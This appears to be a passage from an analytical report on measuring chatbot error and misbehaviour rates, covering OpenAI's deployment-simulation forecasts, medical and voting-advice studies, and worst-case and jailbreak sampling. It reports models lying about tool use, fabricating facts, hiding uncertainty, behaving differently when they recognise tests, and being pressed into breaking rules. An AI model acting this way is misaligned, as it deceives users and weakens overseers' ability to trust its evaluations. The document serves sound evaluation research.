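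Later cards have no equivalent figure. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) has no test of factual accuracy among its baseline safety evaluations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from July and September, test accuracy only on conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error. OpenAI warns against reading the Astra results as error rates in ordinary use, which it expects to be much lower. Peters, in *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%*, reports that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer false claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts about medicine, law and finance, and 37.3% fewer on flagged conversations.

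The imaginary chatbot from earlier in this report shows how far flagged conversations can depart from ordinary use. Of its 18,000 false answers per million questions, 9,600 were to routine questions, 7,800 to obscure ones and 600 to baited ones. If users flagged every false answer, and the developer ran those 18,000 prompts again on the same unchanged model, the expected error rate would be

(9,600 × 1% + 7,800 × 20% + 600 × 60%) / 18,000 = 11.2%

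This is six times the 1.8% that users experience, because the flagged prompts are harder than average. It is also far below 100%, even though the model answered all of these prompts wrongly the first time. A developer who compared the new run with the flagged answers would wrongly conclude that the model had improved a lot. Running both the old and new models on the flagged prompts avoids that mistake, but the comparison still favours the new model if the old one was unusually weak on those prompts.

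OpenAI has also measured deception directly on live traffic. It defines deception as a reply that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions, such as inventing a citation or falsely claiming to have run a tool. Before fully releasing GPT-5.2, OpenAI served it to some users and used another model to read its reasoning in a large sample of conversations. The table compares the result with those from test sets in the same system card.

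| Where OpenAI looked for deception | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Prompts like those that had led to deception before | 11.8% | 5.4% |
| Browsing with a broken tool | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Impossible coding tasks | 17.6% | 25.6% |
| Questions about a missing image, strict answer format | 34.3% | 88.8% |

The rate in real use fell by almost four fifths, while two of the test-set rates rose. Part of the rise on missing images came from prompts that restricted the format of the answer, for example to a whole number, so the answer could not mention that the image was missing. People rarely send such prompts, so they hardly affect the user-weighted rate. But they would matter a great deal to a company whose automated chart-reading service required answers in that format.

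### Forecasting errors before release

Measuring live traffic reveals errors only after some users have encountered them. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) describes a method that OpenAI uses to estimate a model's behaviour before release.

Deployment Simulation starts with conversations people have had with the model already in ChatGPT. The researchers pick user messages at random, delete everything after each one, and have the unreleased model write the next reply in conditions as close to the real product as they can arrange. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour not yet listed. For each kind on the list, a grader (GPT-5 Thinking in this study) marks the replies that show it, and the share it marks becomes the forecast.

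The researchers then freeze the forecast and the grader's instructions. Once the new model is in public use, they apply the same grader to a sample of its real replies and compare the two rates. If a reply to prompt x shows a given misbehaviour with probability e(x), the forecast is

Σ P_old(x) × e_new(x)

and the rate they hope to predict is

Σ P_new(x) × e_new(x)

P_old and P_new are the mixes of prompts that people send to the old and the new model. The method measures the new model's behaviour on the old model's operational profile. The prompts it uses include the earlier part of the conversation, with the old model's replies. The researchers simulate only the next reply, so they don't capture how a conversation would have developed if the new model had taken part from the start. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

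Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment or encouraging a user's delusions, and most of the others concern deception. None covers all false answers. The closest, "fabricated facts", covers only cases in which the model presents something as true although its own reasoning indicates that it isn't. This narrow definition is partly why the measured rate for GPT-5.4 was only 0.32% of replies, far below the share of answers with major factual errors in OpenAI's earlier tests. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for general readers, points out that the technique could forecast any property of a model's replies. Forecasting factual errors would need a grader that checks claims against outside sources.

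### How accurate the forecasts were

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. The researchers publicly registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 and reconstructed what the method would have predicted for the two releases before it.

They compared the simulation with two simpler ways of forecasting. One uses OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real prompts OpenAI had selected because earlier models responded badly to them. The other assumes each misbehaviour will be as common as it was with the previous model.

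The simulation correctly predicted the direction of most large changes. Among the kinds of harmful content that the Challenging Prompts cover, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of these cases (92%). The Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%), all of which the simulation also predicted correctly. Thirteen cases are few, but if the two methods were equally good, the simulation would be unlikely to be right in all five cases where only one method was.

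Three of those five cases concerned extremist content. No model produced any in response to the Challenging Prompts, so the test could not be used to predict whether the rate would rise or fall. The other two concerned help with violent crime. When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, unsafe replies to the Challenging Prompts rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, but in real use they fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000 replies. A new model can do better than its predecessor on the requests people usually send even if it does worse on the ones its predecessor got wrong.

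The 92% also makes the forecasts look more accurate than they were overall, because it covers only changes that turned out to be large. Across all 27 comparable cases, the simulation got the direction right in 20 (74%) and the Challenging Prompts in 16 (59%). Small changes matter less, but a developer deciding whether to release a model can't know in advance which changes will be large, and so has to act on all the forecasts.

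The table compares some forecasts for GPT-5.4 with the outcome. All figures are per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244 | 339 | 247 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The rate of lying about tools more than tripled, and the simulation predicted the new rate to within 5%. The simulation also predicted that the rate of fabricated facts would fall by half, but that rate rose by a fifth.

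The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The measured rate was 21 times the forecast, whereas using GPT-5.2's rate as the forecast would have been off by a factor of about three. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

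Over all three releases, the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, the forecast would typically be about 15 or 6.7. The forecasts also correlated strongly with the outcomes, at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others, so even a crude method would rank them roughly correctly and achieve part of that correlation.

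Assuming no change from the previous model was hard to beat. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than the previous model's rates for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but no better on the overall score that the researchers had chosen in advance. Rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 for 11 kinds, and the simulation was more accurate for 8 of those. It was more accurate for only 3 of the other 9. GPT-5.4 behaved much like GPT-5.2 in many respects, so a forecast of no change was often nearly right, while the simulation added errors of its own. In practice, the simulation is useful for warning of large changes, which a forecast of no change cannot do.

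Williams and colleagues also disclose that they revised the forecasts. They registered the first set on 6 March 2026, just before GPT-5.4's release, then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April. The new forecasts came after the release, but nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. The researchers later found that they had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 268, which had made the assumption of no change look worse than it was. They also corrected a mistake in the estimates from the Challenging Prompts. After the corrections, the simulation did better than those estimates on 6 of 9 kinds of harmful content, down from 8. The March forecasts scored slightly worse than the assumption of no change. The April forecasts initially scored better than that assumption, by a margin small enough to be chance, but the corrections removed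 the lead.

### Separating a poor simulation from a change in users

A forecast can fail because the simulation differs from the real product or because people send the new model different prompts. To separate these causes, the researchers ran a third calculation after the release. They took prompts that users had sent to GPT-5.4 and had the model reply to them again inside the simulation.

Any difference between those simulated replies and GPT-5.4's real ones comes from the simulated environment, since the model and the source of the prompts are the same. Any difference between GPT-5.4's simulated replies to its own users and to GPT-5.2's users comes from the prompts, since the model and the environment are the same. The two ratios multiply to give the total error:

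forecast / real rate = (forecast / simulated rate on new prompts) × (simulated rate on new prompts / real rate)

If one factor is 2 and the other is ½, they cancel, and the forecast is right by luck. A good forecast is therefore weak evidence that the simulation is realistic.

The environment caused most of the error in the worst forecasts. With a perfect copy of the product, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the 21-fold error on calculator hacking must include a factor of at least 8 from the environment. The researchers suspect the main cause was that their software for generating replies differed from ChatGPT's, and they say they have since fixed this.

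Tool responses are harder to reproduce. A web search run today may return different pages from the ones a user would have seen last month. A coding assistant may read and change hundreds of files, and letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. For coding tasks, OpenAI therefore has a second model imitate the tools' responses. It gives this model the original conversation, a copy of the code from the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. In a test on OpenAI employees' coding sessions, a third model tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time when the imitating model lacked these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had them all, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

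The other error comes from changes in what people ask, which better software cannot prevent. People may bring new kinds of work to a more capable model, and news events or the start of a school term can change the mix of questions. Williams and colleagues found that rates often changed more from week to week under one model than when a new model arrived, although the largest changes came with new models. Updates to ChatGPT's standing instructions may explain some of the weekly variation. Williams and colleagues suggest taking prompts from the most recent weeks, which should reduce the error but cannot cover uses that do not exist yet. Bishop's calculations showed how much a shift in use can matter even for conventional software.

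The same drift can make OpenAI's factuality figures out of date, since the 4.8% figure from August 2025 is based on questions people asked before GPT-5's release.

OpenAI now compares one simulation with another, rather than with real traffic, so that faults in the simulated environment partly cancel. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI forecast that the model would misrepresent its work as complete about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on its own users' prompts, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for deceptive behaviour. But OpenAI did not check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 against what happened, because it had changed the simulation too much for a fair comparison.

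### When a model recognises a test

Another advantage of real conversations over questions written for a test is that the model is less likely to detect that it is being tested. A model that behaves better when it detects a test will have a lower error rate on the test than in use.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of its replies to prompts it classifies as tests and 5% of its other replies. If it classifies 99% of test prompts and 5% of users' prompts as tests, its test-set rate will be about 1.0% and its user-weighted rate about 4.8%.

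Williams and colleagues measured how easily GPT-5.2 can tell a test from ordinary use. They gave a fresh copy of the model a full transcript and asked which of the two it came from. They also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for remarks about being tested for good behaviour, and for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the model.

| Source of the conversation | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions such a test | Metagaming |
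|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment Simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| AIME, a mathematics competition | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA, a private question set | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |

The model recognised almost every conventional test, mostly from its format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py. When it mistook real use for a test, the user was often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. It took simulated conversations for tests about as often as real ones.

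A model may be able to identify a test when asked and still behave the same way in it. Tests for scheming, which look for a model pursuing hidden aims, give stronger evidence that behaviour changes. In more than a quarter of these tests, GPT-5.2 mentioned without prompting that it might be in a test, and a monitor that read its reasoning judged that this had often influenced its behaviour. A low rate of misbehaviour in these tests is therefore weak evidence about ordinary use.

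The danger is probably smaller for plain factual questions. When asked, GPT-5.2 identified nearly all of the mathematics and question-answering items as tests, but in its reasoning about them it never mentioned being tested for good behaviour and seldom considered how it would be graded. Noticing a test also can't give a model facts it lacks, though it could lead the model to check its work more carefully or guess more often, and either would make its score a poor guide to ordinary use. For benchmarks such as SimpleQA, the unusual choice of questions is the better-documented reason to distrust the score as an estimate of the everyday error rate.

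### Who is left out, and who can check

Even a sample of real conversations covers only some users. Williams and colleagues used ChatGPT conversations only from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, OpenAI's own employees, ChatGPT Enterprise customers, and traffic from the coding tool Codex and the API, through which other companies build products on OpenAI's models. They also excluded conversations with file attachments because of technical limits.

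These gaps could matter a great deal to some readers. A law firm that uses ChatGPT Enterprise to summarise uploaded contracts falls outside the sample, both because it uses Enterprise and because it uploads files. The sample also excludes temporary chats, which people may choose for medical or legal worries they don't want the service to remember. Williams and colleagues say that the results describe consumers typing into ordinary chats. The sample doesn't show how the missing groups use the product or how often it fails them.

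Outsiders cannot repeat the main measurement because OpenAI cannot publish its users' conversations without violating their privacy. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried a public substitute, WildChat. It contains a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, which people donated in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers took about 100,000 of these conversations, had newer models rewrite the last reply in each, and compared the results with OpenAI's private data.

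WildChat was a usable but weaker guide than recent ChatGPT conversations. Williams and colleagues report an average error of a factor of 2.44 with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with the recent conversations. Predictions from WildChat were also right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. This is a fairly good result for conversations that were two or three years old. About two thirds of them had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting.

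The substitute failed on behaviour that involves tools or long tasks, which are almost absent from WildChat. For six such kinds of misbehaviour, Sheahan and Carroll found estimation errors about 37 times as large as for the rest. That figure may exaggerate the typical gap, because a ratio can become very large when WildChat contains hardly any cases. But the six include fabricated facts, the kind closest to factual error, so WildChat is especially unreliable for an outsider estimating how often ChatGPT invents information.

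Outside researchers also cannot see the full reasoning of OpenAI's models. When the grader could not see it either, the average error in forecasts of deceptive behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, although forecasts of concealed uncertainty became about three times worse. For many purposes, lacking users' prompts is therefore a bigger obstacle than lacking the model's reasoning.

Unlike private data, WildChat lets researchers compare different companies' models on the same conversations. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 of its prompts to 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 Thinking judge the replies. They warn that an OpenAI model may favour replies from other OpenAI models. Anyone can repeat the comparison with a different judge, but outsiders can't do the same for OpenAI's figures on its own traffic.

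For those figures, outsiders can check the registered forecasts and their dates, recalculate the scores from the published rates and look for inconsistencies between documents. They cannot regrade the replies or confirm that the sample was random. Williams and colleagues published several results that were unfavourable to their own method, which makes their account more credible. OpenAI could still publish selectively, since it also decides which rates to measure and when to stop reporting them.

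Sheahan and Carroll propose that AI companies help build newer public collections of volunteers' conversations, with more long tasks and tool use, and test these collections against private traffic. Outsiders could then measure error rates themselves, but they would still have to trust each company's account of how closely the volunteers resemble its users.

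## Medical and voting questions: how the person and the product change the error

Even a random sample of real conversations doesn't show what the person did after reading the chatbot's answer. Someone asking about a headache may leave out an important symptom, misread a correct answer or ignore it, and a count of false answers won't capture any of this. Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford counted wrong decisions as well in their trial, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*. They released it as a preprint in 2025 and published it in Nature Medicine in February 2026.

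### The Oxford trial of medical advice

The researchers and a group of doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a life-threatening brain haemorrhage, according to Reuters (2026). The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) mentions two others, a young man with a severe headache after a night out and a new mother who is constantly exhausted and out of breath.

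Nearly 1,300 members of the public in the UK worked through the scenarios. They had to name the conditions that might be responsible and decide what to do, such as seeing a GP or going to hospital. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use anything else, such as an internet search.

The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, which named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 35% of cases and the right action in about 44%, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. The control group did at least as well as the people using the models, according to Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*.

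In naming conditions, the models alone were wrong about 5% of the time and people using them were wrong over 65% of the time, so nearly all the error arose in the conversation. In choosing an action, the models alone were wrong 44% of the time, and people using them were wrong about 56% of the time.

The University of Oxford reports that people often did not know what information the model needed, and that small differences in how they asked led to very different answers. The models also mixed good advice with bad, and users struggled to tell them apart. Some users misunderstood or ignored the advice, according to Free Malaysia Today's *AI chatbots give bad health advice, research finds* (2026).

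These losses multiply. Suppose that 60% of users give the model enough information, that the model then suggests the right condition 95% of the time, and that 60% of users pick it out from the other suggestions. If everyone else fails, the share who end up with the right condition is

0.60 × 0.95 × 0.60 = 34%

Both 60% figures are invented, but they show how two thirds of users can end up without the right answer even when the model errs only once in twenty cases. A model that never erred would raise the share of users who get the right answer only from 34% to 36%.

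Many of the 65% of participants who failed with a chatbot would have failed without one, as people in the control group did, so 65% is not the share that the chatbots misled. The chatbots' effect is the difference in failure rate between the groups, which nobody could calculate from the chatbots' answers alone. The participants were also acting out somebody else's illness. A real patient knows the symptoms firsthand but may be frightened or confused, so the error rate among real patients could be higher or lower.

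A cheaper method is to have a second language model play the patient. Bean and colleagues tried this too, but the results with simulated patients did not predict the failures of the real participants. A language model with a full description of the case in its prompt probably passes on the details more reliably than a person does.

All three models date from 2024, and their successors are much more capable. But more medical knowledge would not have helped much with naming conditions, because the old models already did that 95% of the time on their own. A newer model might do better by asking about missing symptoms or ending with one clear recommendation, but only another trial with people can show whether it does.

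### How much the prompt matters

Small differences in a request can change the answer in other fields too. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, gave 17 language models 270 programming requests, nearly all of which contained a trap. Some asked for a software package that does not exist, and others for something mathematically impossible. A model passed if it refused or found a sound answer, for example by correcting the misspelt name of a real package. The models made something up in 54% of their answers. An attacker can exploit this by publishing malicious code under a package name that models tend to invent, and a developer who follows the answer will install it.

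Dasu and colleagues then asked whether the prompt or the model better predicted the outcome, and the prompt did. If an invented answer scores 1 and any other answer 0, the variance of all the scores is 0.54 × 0.46, or about 0.25. The variance of the 17 models' average scores is about 0.036, or 15% of the total, while the variance of the 270 prompts' average scores is 34% of the total. The standard deviation of these averages is about 29 percentage points for prompts and about 19 for models. The remaining half of the variance comes from particular models failing on particular prompts, and from chance.

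These shares would change with different prompts or models. The models ranged from small ones released in 2023 to one with 671 billion parameters, so a comparison of today's leading products would probably attribute less of the variance to the model. The prompts also varied widely. When a request named a nonexistent JavaScript package, the models treated it as real 94% of the time, but they treated misspelt names as real only 14% of the time. With 270 requests of one type, the prompt would have explained less of the variance.

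Tone also made a difference. Requests for an example for a company's internal documents led to inventions 64% of the time, compared with 43% for more casual requests from someone learning the programming language. The 95% confidence interval for this gap runs from 8 to 34 percentage points. NewsGuard's leading prompts assume a false claim and its neutral ones don't, but most of these requests contained a false assumption whatever their tone. Each request appeared in only one tone, so some of the gap could come from differences in what was requested. The order of the tones stayed the same when Dasu and colleagues adjusted for the type of request.

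### Errors later in a conversation

In a conversation, the model's own earlier answers become part of the prompt. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, tested models in conversations of three exchanges. Each began with a difficult question about law, research papers, medical guidelines or coding, and a language model playing the user wrote the two follow-up questions. In law, research and medicine, the share of claims unsupported by their sources rose as the conversation went on. In coding, where they counted errors by whole answer instead of by claim, the error rate fell. They attribute this to coding conversations narrowing from building a program to fixing one function in it.

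The models repeated some of their early errors in later answers. On research questions, GPT-5.2 gave 166 incorrect references in its first answers and repeated 34 of them (20%) later. Claude Opus 4.5 gave 256 and repeated 10 (4%). Copying therefore probably accounts for only a small part of the errors in later answers, although an early mistake can also cause new errors without being repeated word for word.

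The share of conversations that contain a falsehood depends on both the error rate per answer and how often errors repeat. If a conversation has three answers, and each independently has a 10% chance of containing a falsehood, about 27% of conversations will contain at least one. But if 10% of conversations repeat the same falsehood in all three answers and the rest contain none, the rates per answer and per conversation are both 10%. An evaluator who wants the rate per conversation therefore has to grade whole conversations.

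Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had the lowest average error rate in the study, at 30%. This figure does not estimate everyday performance, because Fan and colleagues chose hard questions and told the models to cite a source for every factual claim. Their follow-up questions also came from a simulated user, and the Oxford trial found that simulated users were a poor substitute for people.

### Seven chatbots on voting rules

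On the day before the US midterm elections of November 2026, McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported for NPR on a test of seven AI products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, and Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode. A consultancy ran the test for a nonprofit organisation, Innovating for the Public Good (2026). According to its announcement, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, the researchers took their prompts word for word from Google's most common autocomplete suggestions. The questions covered 63 closely fought races.

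Autocomplete suggestions are closer to real use than questions an analyst makes up. But they come from a search engine and do not show how often people ask a chatbot each question, so the result is still a test-set error rate.

In October, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote contained an outdated or inaccurate fact. The testers judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day. According to Innovating for the Public Good, the error rate on these questions was about 33% for Claude, 25% for Copilot and 10% for ChatGPT. If all seven products gave the same number of answers, the other four averaged about 7%.

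The 13.9% therefore depends on giving each product equal weight. If voters divided their questions equally among the five products other than Claude and Copilot, the rate would be about 8%. If they all used Claude, it would be 33%. Calculating the rate for the whole electorate would require knowing each product's share of voting questions.

Other tests before the same election produced very different rates, partly because they counted different things. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tested six models for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, by asking 15 questions about voting in each of ten states, in English and Spanish. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study by the company Forum AI, which asked four chatbots about elections and other news topics.

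| Test | What counted as a failure | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Seven products, October | Could mislead a voter | 5.9% |
| Seven products, October | Outdated or inaccurate | 13.9% |
| Six models, June, in English | Outdated or inaccurate | 12% |
| Six models, June, in English | Outdated, inaccurate, incomplete or unclear | 29% |
| Four chatbots, published in May | At least one factual error | 36% |
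| Four chatbots, published in May | Inaccurate, biased or poorly sourced | 90% |

The gap between 12% and 29% consists of answers that may contain no falsehood. De la Fuente and colleagues called an answer incomplete if its main point was correct but it left out a necessary step, so that a voter who followed it could miss a deadline or have a ballot rejected. The error probability e(x) used so far counts only falsehoods, so it would exclude these answers, although they can lead to the same result as false ones.

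The error rate also depends on the task. In *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) of The Washington Post asked six chatbots to list every race and candidate for addresses in every US county. The chatbots failed to identify the address's congressional district 48% of the time. A guide with dozens of names also has many more places for an error than an answer about one deadline.

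### Testing the model or testing the product

Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic disputed the result for Claude. The researchers had run part of their test through the API, the interface for programmers, and Anthropic's spokesperson, Michael Aciman, said that some of Claude's safeguards may therefore have been inactive. Innovating for the Public Good replied that a separate internal check had found Claude's answers through the API and the website comparable.

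Anthropic's objection is plausible, because the company behind a consumer chatbot adds standing instructions and filters, decides when the model searches the web, and may supply the user's location or earlier chats. Programmers who use the API have to set up many of these things themselves. De la Fuente and colleagues tested five of their six models through the API, with web search switched on and the location set to the relevant state. They still warn that a voter might see different answers in the consumer product.

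In January 2024, about 50 election officials, researchers and other experts tested five models through developer interfaces. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reports that about half of the answers were judged inaccurate by most of the testers who rated them. The organisers acknowledged in the Las Vegas Sun that these interfaces do not always give the same answers as the chatbots' websites.

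Agreement between the two 2026 tests cannot settle the dispute, because both used the API. In one of them, de la Fuente and colleagues found that 36% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's English answers were wrong, outdated or incomplete. A better check would be to send the same prompts through the API and the website on the same day, and have people grade the answers without knowing which route each came from. If the error rate is about 30%, some 650 prompts through each route would be enough to measure the difference to within five percentage points.

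The right route depends on the purpose. The website's error rate matters to a voter who uses the website, while the API's matters more to a company building its own voting assistant on the model. A deployment claim should therefore name the product as well as the model, and it should include a date because a company can change the product without changing the model. Aciman said that Anthropic had recently updated the standing instructions on Claude's website to improve its responses to people who ask for voting advice.

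### Differences between users

The same product can also be less accurate for some users than for others. De la Fuente and colleagues asked their questions in English and Spanish, and rated 71% of the English answers accurate and complete, but 55% of the Spanish ones. All six models did worse in Spanish. GPT-5.5 fell from 89% to 82%, and Meta's Muse Spark from 61% to 38%. Most of the overall decline came from answers that left out necessary details, but the share of outdated or inaccurate answers also rose, from 12% to 18%.

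Questions in Spanish were also less likely to get an answer. Innovating for the Public Good asked four of its questions in Spanish in Arizona, Nevada and Texas and got a refusal, an error message or no answer 32% of the time, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

An overall average can hide such a gap. In the test by de la Fuente and colleagues, the failure rate was 29% for English speakers and 45% for Spanish speakers. If a tenth of voters asked in Spanish, the overall rate would be 30.6%, barely above the rate for English speakers.

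A user's education may affect the error rate even when everybody writes in English. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara tested this in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) by placing a short invented biography of the user before each multiple-choice question. The models tended to answer less accurately when the biography described somebody with less education or weaker English. The questions stayed the same, so the biography must have caused the difference. Real users seldom introduce themselves this way, and the models are now old, so the size of the effect in current products could be quite different.

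Real users with less education or weaker English may face a second disadvantage if they find it harder to describe a problem or to spot bad advice. A test that uses the same questions for everyone cannot detect this. Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that MIT researchers are studying how chatbots' election answers vary by user, but consider it too early to draw firm conclusions about accuracy or bias.

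### Counting answers, conversations or decisions

A voter looking up a registration deadline usually asks only one question, so the error rate per answer is a suitable measure. The grader must also count an answer as wrong if it omits a necessary step.

Errors are better counted per conversation than per answer when users ask follow-up questions or press the chatbot to change its answer. NPR asked five chatbots which candidates to vote for in New York, and all five declined at first. After two or three prompts, including one that said the user was in a hurry, four of them gave a list of candidates. Those four broke their rule against recommending candidates, which a test of first answers alone would have missed. Anthropic said that Claude's lists were only responses to the criteria in the prompts. OpenAI objected that the test was designed to provoke this response and did not represent how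 most voters use ChatGPT. That objection is about how often such conversations happen, not what chatbots do in them. Anthropic found that users asked who or what to vote for in about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude in one week of September.

For medical advice, the patient's decision matters most, and measuring it requires a control group. The same is true of voting, but the voting tests observed no voters. The 5.9% figure is the share of answers that testers judged could mislead someone, but a voter might notice the mistake or check an official website. A trial like Oxford's could give people a state and a set of circumstances, let half of them use a chatbot, and ask everyone when and how they would vote. If about 40% of people got it wrong, the researchers would need roughly 740 people in each group to measure the chatbot's effect to within five percentage points. Sending 740 prompts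 to a chatbot is much cheaper, which helps explain why most evaluators count answers.

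## Estimating rare and worst-case failures

Anyone can get a chatbot to produce a falsehood by asking for one. Almost any system will write that the Moon is made of cheese if a user requests it, so e(x) for that prompt is close to 1. The worst-case rate over all possible prompts is therefore close to 100% for almost every chatbot, regardless of its quality. To make a useful claim, an evaluator has to state which prompts are allowed, how many attempts the tester gets, and what counts as the system's own error.

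### Limiting the prompts

One reasonable limit is to let testers reword a question only if its meaning stays the same. *SECA* (2025) describes an automated search for hallucinations that follows this rule and also requires the new wording to sound natural. Questions with similar wording can still differ in meaning. For example, the equations 24 = 2p and 24 = 3p differ by one digit but have different solutions. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) adapts the search from multiple-choice questions to open-ended ones. It treats two versions as having the same meaning only if each implies the other, with no information added or left out. If the original question contains no false premise and the system answers an allowed rewording falsely, the error comes from the system rather than the question.

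A search for failures can only show that the worst case is at least as bad as the worst failure found. Finding none is weak evidence of safety, because nobody can try every allowed prompt. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* therefore argues that developers should estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure without having to find an input that causes one.

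The definition of failure matters as much as the limit on prompts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful requests. Some were for things that no reasonable reading of the AI companies' rules forbids, such as tips on using adult dating apps, yet a helpful answer counted as a safety failure. An evaluator who counts falsehoods has to decide in advance how to treat fiction, summaries of a false document the user supplied, and answers that repeat a false claim with a warning.

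### How the number of attempts changes the rate

If a prompt produces a failure with probability p, and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one failure in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Failure probability per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most probable answer, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it answered each request 10,000 times with normal randomness, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1% to 27%.

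Success rates from tests that allow different numbers of attempts are therefore not comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study that reported success rates of 89% and 31% for two ways of getting round a model's safeguards. For the method with the 89% rate, the researchers drew 392 answers to each request and graded the most promising one. For the other, they graded a single answer. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts, so the comparison does not show which method is better. In their own experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues sent a model 160 plain requests, without any special technique, and drew 50 answers to each at a high temperature. At least one answer succeeded for 83% of the requests. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 specialised methods on the same model, also with about 50 attempts, though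 it used a different grader.

The average success rate for one attempt isn't enough to calculate the rate for many attempts, because that also depends on how p varies between prompts. For example, two chatbots could both fail on 1% of first attempts, but the first fails 1% of the time on every prompt, while the second fails 10% of the time on a tenth of the prompts and never on the others. After 100 attempts per prompt, the first has failed at least once on 63% of prompts and the second on 10%. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found this effect in real data. The formula held for each prompt, but the average over all prompts rose much more slowly because a few prompts had a tiny p.

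The right budget depends on who is asking. Someone who looks up a fact usually asks once, while someone trying to defeat a safeguard may ask hundreds of times. A popular question is also asked many times, though each person may ask only once, so some users will probably receive a false answer even if e(x) is small.

Graders can distort comparisons even when the budgets are equal. In another example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each fail half the time, and a grader judges 80% of each system's answers correctly. But the grader reports failure rates of 46% for the first system and 60% for the second, because it misses more of the first's failures and wrongly marks more of the second's acceptable answers as failures.

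### Failures too rare to appear in a test

Suppose a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations. The chance that it appears at all in a random sample of a million is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%

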